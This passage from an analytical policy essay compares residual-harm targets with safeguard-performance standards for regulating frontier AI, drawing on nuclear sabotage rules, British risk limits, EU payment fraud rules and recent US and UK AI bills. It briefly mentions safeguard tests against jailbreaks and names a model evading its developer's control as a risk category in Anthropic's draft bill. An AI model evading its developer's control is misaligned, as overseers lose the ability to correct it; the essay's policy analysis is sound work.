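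For sabotage, the NRC uses a performance standard called the design basis threat, a description of the attackers that a plant must be able to defeat. The standard does not depend on how likely an attack is. The public version describes a well-trained, armed and determined group that may have inside help, and it includes vehicle bombs and cyberattacks. The NRC keeps the group's size and the details of its equipment secret.

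A 2005 federal law requires inspectors to test the guards with mock attacks at least once every three years. The test needs definitions of both the attacker and failure. NRC's *Plants and materials, physical protection* mentions an earlier study of which equipment and areas a plant must protect, and a 1999 staff proposal to clarify what counts as radiological sabotage, partly to improve these evaluations. Without a definition of failure, inspectors could not tell whether an intruder who got through the fence but never reached the safety equipment had succeeded.

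The design basis threat does not cover every possible attacker. NRC regulations exempt plant owners from having to defend against attacks by an enemy of the United States, because defending against those remains the government's job. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the NRC thoroughly reviewed security at nuclear plants and later required them to prepare for a stronger threat. It did not base that change on a new calculation of expected deaths. But when the NRC chooses how strong an attacker a plant must defeat, it also decides how much risk from stronger attackers to leave to others.

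Like a mock attack on a reactor, a test of AI safeguards specifies an attacker and a definition of success. But a reactor's guards are among the last obstacles before a disaster, so a successful mock attack comes close to demonstrating harm. A safeguard score is weaker evidence about harm because an AI model's safeguards come much earlier in an attack.

Attackers can also attack an AI model thousands of times with little risk, whereas a failed assault on a reactor probably ends in death or prison. But a regulator can test an AI model much more often than it can test a power plant.

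### Britain's limits on the risk of death

Britain's Health and Safety Executive published its approach to tolerable risk from nuclear power in 1988 and later extended it to other industries. Koessler and colleagues report that, for nuclear power, a yearly risk of death to a member of the public is currently unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between these levels, the operator has to make the risk as low as reasonably practicable, which means adding protection unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. As in the vinyl chloride ruling, cost matters only once the risk is below a fixed upper limit.

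Limits on individual risk would work badly for AI misuse. They protect people who live near a particular site, but an engineered epidemic could endanger everyone. Righetti's ranges imply a mean of nearly 60,000 deaths a year if AI crosses his two thresholds. Across eight billion people, that is an annual risk of about 7 in a million per person, far below Britain's upper limit. If that were the only limit and it applied worldwide, it would allow 800,000 deaths a year.

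The Health and Safety Executive has a separate criterion for large accidents. In 2001 it proposed that an accident killing at least 50 people at a single major industrial site should be intolerable if its estimated chance is more than 1 in 5,000 a year. Righetti's 1% yearly chance of an epidemic with more than 10,000 deaths is 50 times that limit. The comparison is rough, because his estimate covers the whole world rather than one site. Still, an AI regulator that borrowed only the limit on individual risk would approve a danger that is intolerable under the British criterion for large accidents.

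### Does deliberate attack explain the difference?

The NRC's two approaches are good evidence that it does. The same agency regulates the same reactors, and in both cases it wants to prevent a release of radioactive material. For accidents it published a tolerable level of harm, but for sabotage it defined an attacker that plants must be able to defend against.

A harm target can be hard to enforce even when there is no adversary. The 1970 health standard for air pollution achieved little, and plants now have to meet technology standards first. Regulators may also set a harm target that nobody can confirm by testing. Koessler and colleagues cite an example from US aviation, which limits failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing to one in a billion per flight-hour.

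The rules on payment fraud are a counterexample in the other direction. A 2018 EU regulation on payment security normally requires banks and other payment companies to check a customer's identity in two ways. A company may skip the second check for online card payments of up to €100 if fraud is no more than 0.13% of the value of such payments. For payments of up to €500, the limit is 0.01%. The company must also screen each payment for signs of fraud.

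This residual-harm target works against criminals who adapt because customers report fraud and the company recalculates its fraud rate every quarter. If criminals find a new method, the losses raise the rate, and the company loses the exemption if the rate stays above the limit. The regulator does not have to predict what the criminals will do. The company also reports losses that have already occurred, which leaves less room for slanted estimates than the German banks had when they forecast defaults.

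| Hazard | Published harm figure | What companies have to do | Can anyone count the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous air pollutants (US) | Lifetime cancer risk of about 1 in 10,000 for the most exposed person | Meet emission standards | Rarely, so EPA models it |
| Reactor accidents (US) | 0.1% of the risk from other accidents or other causes of cancer | Meet engineering and operating rules | Rarely, but precursors provide evidence |
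| Reactor sabotage (US) | None | Be able to defeat a defined attacker | No |
| Online card fraud (EU) | 0.01% to 0.13% of payment value, depending on the size of the payment | Check identity in two ways unless fraud is below the limit | Yes, every quarter |

The choice between harm targets and performance standards seems to depend more on how often harm occurs than on whether someone intends it. Where losses are common, a regulator can enforce a limit on them directly, even when criminals cause them. Where harm is rare or hard to trace, companies mostly have to meet standards that inspectors can check. Intent matters mainly in these cases, because scientists can estimate the risk of a reactor accident or a pollutant from physical and medical evidence, but have much less evidence when the risk depends on a few people's decisions.

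By this reasoning, a harm target for AI would be most practical for fraud and common cybercrime. But a payment company learns about fraud from its own customers, while an AI developer may never hear from the victims of someone who used its model. A regulator would need to combine victims' reports with the developer's logs, and even then it might not know whether a crime would have happened without the model.

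Biological misuse is closer to reactor sabotage, and a regulator could define attackers for it in a similar way. For a public model, one attacker might be a novice with $30,000 and a published jailbreak, and another might be a trained biologist with more money and time. The developer would have to show that its safeguards hold up against each. When the NRC designs a mock attack, it can start from the plant's vital equipment, because a saboteur has to disable that equipment to cause a radioactive release. An AI regulator, however, would have to cover many routes to harm, and attackers could switch to a route or another company's model that the test left out.

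## Why AI law rarely sets a harm target

AI laws and bills often include a figure for deaths or dollar damage, but almost none limits expected harm. The figure usually defines which dangers the law covers, without setting a limit on how likely they may be.

### Deaths and dollars as definitions

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also have one of a few listed causes, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon. Large developers must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing such risks.

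Suppose one model adds a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an attack that kills 10,000 people, and another adds 40 deaths a year in attacks that each kill one person. Only the first model's risk can count as catastrophic, although the first adds 10 expected deaths a year and the second adds 40. The law sets no limit even on the first model's risk. The developer uses its own framework to decide whether that risk is low enough.

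The definition does settle one question about the baseline, because it excludes information that people can get in similar form from a public source other than a general-purpose AI model. A developer can therefore argue that a textbook already provides the information, but cannot make that argument about a competitor's chatbot.

The wording of the European Union's AI Act comes closer to a harm target. The Act requires that the overall residual risk of "high-risk" systems "is judged to be acceptable", in a rule quoted by Koessler and colleagues, but it does not set a numerical threshold.

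The EU's 2025 code of practice lets the developers that sign it set their own criteria for acceptable risk from the most capable general-purpose models. They must define measurable risk tiers, mainly in terms of what a model can do, add a safety margin, and go ahead only if they find the risk acceptable. The tiers may include estimates of harm but do not have to. xAI's current framework, which dropped the company's 1-in-20 limit, also refers to tiers and margins.

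### "Unreasonable" risk

California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, mainly because the bill covered only the largest models and applied regardless of whether anyone would use them in risky settings. The veto is therefore weak evidence that the harm test was unacceptable.

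An unreasonable-risk test considers expected harm but does not set a fixed ceiling. In negligence cases, US courts sometimes compare the cost of a precaution with the expected harm it would prevent. Suppose a repair to a model costs $20 million a year and would prevent five expected deaths a year, each valued at $10 million. Omitting the repair would be unreasonable because the repair costs less than the $50 million of harm it would prevent, even if the model adds only six deaths a year and so meets a ceiling of 10. A model that adds 30 deaths a year might still pass the test if its benefits were large and no affordable precaution would reduce the harm.

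The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 also banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after negotiating amendments that brought it closer to California's law, and these appear to have removed the ban. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* counts New York among three states with frontier AI laws, but finds that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to deal adequately with the risks, which would be wrong if New York still had its ban.

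Illinois, the third state, will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*. Those audits check compliance, so they can only be as demanding as the rules themselves. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, the most ambitious state bills have generally failed, while modest ones that mirror what companies already do have become law.

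AI law is unusual in relying on words such as "unreasonable" and "acceptable". Koessler and colleagues found that when regulators in other industries set a limit on risk, they very rarely define it only in words.

### Uncertain estimates

The main objection to a numerical limit is that nobody can estimate the harm well enough. Righetti's 90% range for expected deaths if AI crosses his two thresholds runs from 1,200 to 305,000 a year. Koessler and colleagues attribute such uncertainty in AI risk estimates partly to the shortage of past incidents, the difficulty of anticipating unknown dangers, and poor understanding of why AI systems fail.

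Regulators could still use Righetti's range to enforce a ceiling of 10 deaths, which lies far below it, but the range is too imprecise to enforce a ceiling of 10,000. Estimates this rough can therefore support only a very strict or very lenient ceiling.

Regulators can also attach milder consequences to an uncertain estimate. Koessler and colleagues think the estimates should be more reliable the more a decision depends on them. An estimate too rough to justify a ban might still justify another month of testing.

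### The politics of a tolerable number

A government that publishes a ceiling of 10 deaths a year can expect to be asked why it accepts 10 deaths. The reaction to a draft bill from Anthropic shows how easily people read a figure this way. The bill would let the government stop a model that threatened to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* said in its headline that the bill "only kicks in" at 50 deaths or $1 billion, although the figure describes the size of a threatened event rather than a number of deaths the law would permit.

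Lawmakers also have no standard figure to adopt. Most regulators seem to have copied their limits from other industries or countries, but Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly chance of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion. That 100,000-fold range is far wider than the spread in Righetti's estimates.

The alternative is to weigh harms against benefits. Shipping regulators did this by using airlines' revenue to measure aviation's benefit, calculating that benefit per death risked, and applying the same ratio to ships. Koessler and colleagues doubt that revenue would be a good measure for AI, because a company's income may not reflect the value of a scientific advance.

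One reply to the political objection is that companies already decide, implicitly, how much harm to accept each time they release a model. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the UK House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, concludes that the government, accountable to Parliament, must decide which risks society should accept. This is a good argument about who should decide, but it does not make the decision less politically risky. A minister who publishes a ceiling on harm can expect blame for any deaths below it, and can deflect that blame by requiring a safeguard test instead.

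### Harm with many causes

A general-purpose model, like electricity, has countless uses, and its developer can't foresee them all or reasonably be held responsible for them all. Koessler and colleagues accept this objection to harm targets but think it calls for rules about which effects count. They suggest, for example, counting harm caused by malicious users but not harm to workers whom AI replaces. They think the case for limits is strongest when a single event could do enormous damage and no other company, such as one that built a product on the model, could be held accountable.

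A rule that sets a harm target has to specify what it means for a model to cause harm. Lawyers often test causation by asking whether the harm would have occurred but for the defendant's action. Suppose an attacker uses one model but could have got identical help from another. The attack would have happened without the first model, so under this test its developer did not cause the harm. Neither did the second developer, because nobody used its model. California's law avoids this result because its test is whether a model materially contributed to the harm.

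Even a clear rule on causation does not settle how to divide a limit on total harm among developers. A minimum safeguard score avoids this problem because each developer can meet it separately.

### Going to court before anyone is hurt

A government that wants to stop a model's release has to justify the decision before any harm occurs, and the developer may challenge it. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) describes Senate negotiations in September over a duty to take reasonable precautions. The commerce secretary could demand proof that a developer was meeting the duty. Negotiators were also considering giving federal courts a role when the government wanted to block a model. Reuters could not establish what would count as reasonable.

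A harm estimate is hard to use under the usual standard of proof in US civil cases, which is whether a claim is more likely true than not. Suppose the law sets a ceiling of 10 added deaths a year, and analysts think there is a 60% chance that a model adds 2 and a 40% chance that it adds 42. The expected toll is 18, which is above the ceiling. But if the government had to prove that the model adds more than 10 deaths, it would lose, because the chance of that is only 40%.

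Careful drafting can solve this particular problem. If the law limited the expected toll and specified how to calculate it, the court would only have to decide whether 18 was a sound estimate. A judge might even find a number easier to apply than a word like "reasonable", although each side would still bring experts with different estimates of how many people will attack.

Another solution is to make developers obtain approval before releasing a model, as the American AI Security Act, a bill introduced in the House of Representatives on 10 November, would do. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that developers would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to the model first. The NSA would have 30 days, or 60 with an extension, to examine whether the model could enable serious cyberattacks or help with weapons. Developers could generally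 release the model only if they carried out the NSA's recommendations, unless the government missed its deadline. This would spare the government from having to prove expected harm in court first, but developers would not know in advance how much risk was too much.

### Information that each side keeps

Developers and governments each have only part of the information needed to estimate harm. Koessler and colleagues point out that companies know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments have intelligence about attackers and society's vulnerabilities. In the harm model described earlier, the developer can measure how long it takes to get past the safeguards, but an intelligence agency is better placed to estimate the number of attempts.

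A regulator that relies on the developer's half of the estimate may have to redo it, which takes expertise, staff and access to the model. The UK committee notes that the AI Security Institute depends on voluntary cooperation, which does not guarantee that it sees a model before release or that anyone acts when its assessment differs from the company's. The usual response is to make access compulsory. Compulsory access would also help regulators test safeguards, so the need for data is an argument against a harm target only to the extent that a harm target needs more data than a safeguard target.

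Secrecy about threats is harder to overcome. An agency that published its estimate of how many groups are seeking a biological weapon might reveal what it knows and how it found out. The White House has kept even its voluntary framework for testing frontier models confidential since finalizing it in August, so outsiders cannot tell what standards the government wants companies to meet, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, told CBS News that the public has a right to know how the government interprets the law.

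The Semafor column *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* concedes that nobody would accept secret safety tests for cars. It still defends some secrecy because early access to the models could help the government with cyber offence and defence, activities it would want to keep private anyway.

A government could publish a harm ceiling and keep the sensitive inputs secret, much as US nuclear regulators conceal the size of the attacking group that plants must be able to defeat. But a developer cannot calculate whether it meets the ceiling without knowing how many attackers to assume. The regulator would have to do the final calculation itself or share the figures with company staff who have security clearances, and in either case the public could not check the result. With a safeguard target, a regulator can publish the required score without disclosing anything about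 real attackers.

### Limits that inform a decision

Given these difficulties, Koessler and colleagues recommend using harm limits cautiously rather than abandoning them. They suggest that a company or regulator first state how much risk is too much, then map the routes from a model's abilities to harm, and finally look for the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the limit. That level becomes the capability threshold, which evaluators can test for directly.

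They see two advantages over choosing capability thresholds alone. First, measuring harm in a common unit, such as deaths or dollars, lets a company check whether it is accepting far more risk from cyberattacks than from biological weapons. Second, a company can commit to a limit before it estimates the risk. It should do so because, once it has an estimate, it has a strong incentive to judge the risk acceptable.

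The decision should still not rest on the estimate alone. If the estimate exceeds the limit, the company might have to run further tests with outside evaluators, or notify its board or a regulator, who could have the power to veto the release. A company could also keep a capability threshold that appears to allow too much risk if it thinks the estimate is unreliable or the capability very beneficial. Koessler and colleagues would give harm limits a larger role as estimates improve, and they think governments are the most legitimate bodies to set the limits.

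The weak point is that the company can overrule the estimate. It has the strongest interest in releasing the model, yet it would judge whether the evidence against release is reliable. A regulator could remove this conflict of interest and keep most of the flexibility by requiring companies to get its approval for each exception.

Some groups want much firmer rules. In a September letter to Senate leaders, a coalition including FAR.AI called for mandatory safety standards set by the government rather than by companies, arguing that transparency will fall short without them (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). The coalition does not specify whether the standards should limit harm or test safeguards, so it disagrees with Koessler and colleagues mainly about how binding the rules should be.

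The Cato Institute's *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* prefers standards from NIST, which are usually voluntary, because NIST develops them with industry and keeps revising them. That flexibility is valuable when methods change this quickly. But a developer could ignore a voluntary standard it found too expensive, and that developer's safeguards may be the ones that most need improving.

### Proposals of late 2026

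The UK committee's report, published on 18 November, lists ten gaps in British AI safety policy. The first, covered under the heading "Define the harms and acceptable risks", is the absence of risk thresholds and definitions of acceptable harm. If the government responded by setting a limit on expected harm, that limit would be a residual-harm target.

The committee's summary gives no figure, though, and its report also calls for a legal duty on developers to prevent harm. Depending on its wording, that duty could work more like the "reasonable precautions" under discussion in the US Senate. The committee can only make recommendations, and the government normally has two months to reply to them.

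Anthropic's draft bill is much more specific. Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, relaying a Politico report, says the risk would have to be foreseeable and imminent, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Registered evaluators would review developers periodically and report any such risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. Developers could pay the evaluators as long as the fee did not depend on the outcome. Only the Commerce Department could act on a report, and only by asking a federal judge in Washington to halt the model.

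Although the draft bill contains figures, it would create an emergency power and duties to test and report, not a residual-harm target. A model that added a 1% yearly chance of an epidemic killing 10,000 people would add 100 expected deaths a year, but a judge might well decide that a 1% chance was not imminent.

It would probably also have prevented the Commerce Department from suspending Fable 5 by letter in June, so Anthropic has an obvious interest in it. The law firm Baker Botts notes in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) that the draft borrows language from California and that no disclosed incident has caused damage on that scale. Reuters quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who called the draft "pretty reasonable" but "weaker" than the FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July.

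The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend development that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). It would also require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers. These verifiers would assess whether a company's measures "achieve acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", according to *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026), a summary from the office of co-sponsor Rep. Lori Trahan. They could judge that by the harm that remains or by how well safeguards perform in tests, and the choice would determine which kind of target the law created.

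*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, an undated US proposal, names no author, so it is hard to tell who supports it. It would have NIST, the national laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies agree within six months on a scale of AI hazard levels, with required safeguards for each level. The scheme is modelled on the Department of Energy's categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels for laboratories. Federal examiners based inside AI companies would check that the safeguards matched the hazard.

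The hazard scale would be a safeguard-performance target if each level came with a test and a pass mark. If each level only listed measures, a developer could adopt them all and still have safeguards that were easy to break. One advantage of the scale over a single pass mark for all models is that it would require less of a model with little dangerous ability.

Two other proposals do not specify which kind of standard to set. Senator Maria Cantwell's framework, published on 7 October, would have NIST write risk-based standards and independent auditors verify compliance before release (MeriTalk, *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*). In California, an expert group convened by Governor Newsom recommended on 18 November that the state set baseline standards itself and gain the power to order an emergency shutdown (Random Lengths News, *California Strengthens Nation-Leading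 AI Safety Standards*, 2026).

| Proposal | What the government would set | Kind of target |
|---|---|---|
| UK committee report | Acceptable harms and risk thresholds | Residual-harm, if the thresholds limit expected harm |
| Anthropic's draft bill | A scale of imminent harm that justifies a court order | Neither |
| *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* | Hazard levels and safeguards for each | Safeguard-performance, if the safeguards have pass marks |
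| FRONTIER Act | Licences for verifiers who judge whether mitigation is acceptable | Depends on how they define "acceptable" |
| American AI Security Act | Recommendations for each model after an NSA review | Neither |
| Cantwell framework | Risk-based standards from NIST | Not specified |
| California recommendations | Baseline standards and a shutdown power | Not specified |

The American proposals may change soon, because Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act and may proceed without her Republican co-author. The reported changes would preserve stricter state laws, expand incident reporting and require audits of AI systems that help build their successors, but they do not include a limit on expected harm.

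Any federal bill would also need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto. In September he suggested that existing powers were adequate, and on 4 December AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported that he still objected to anything that might hinder the industry.
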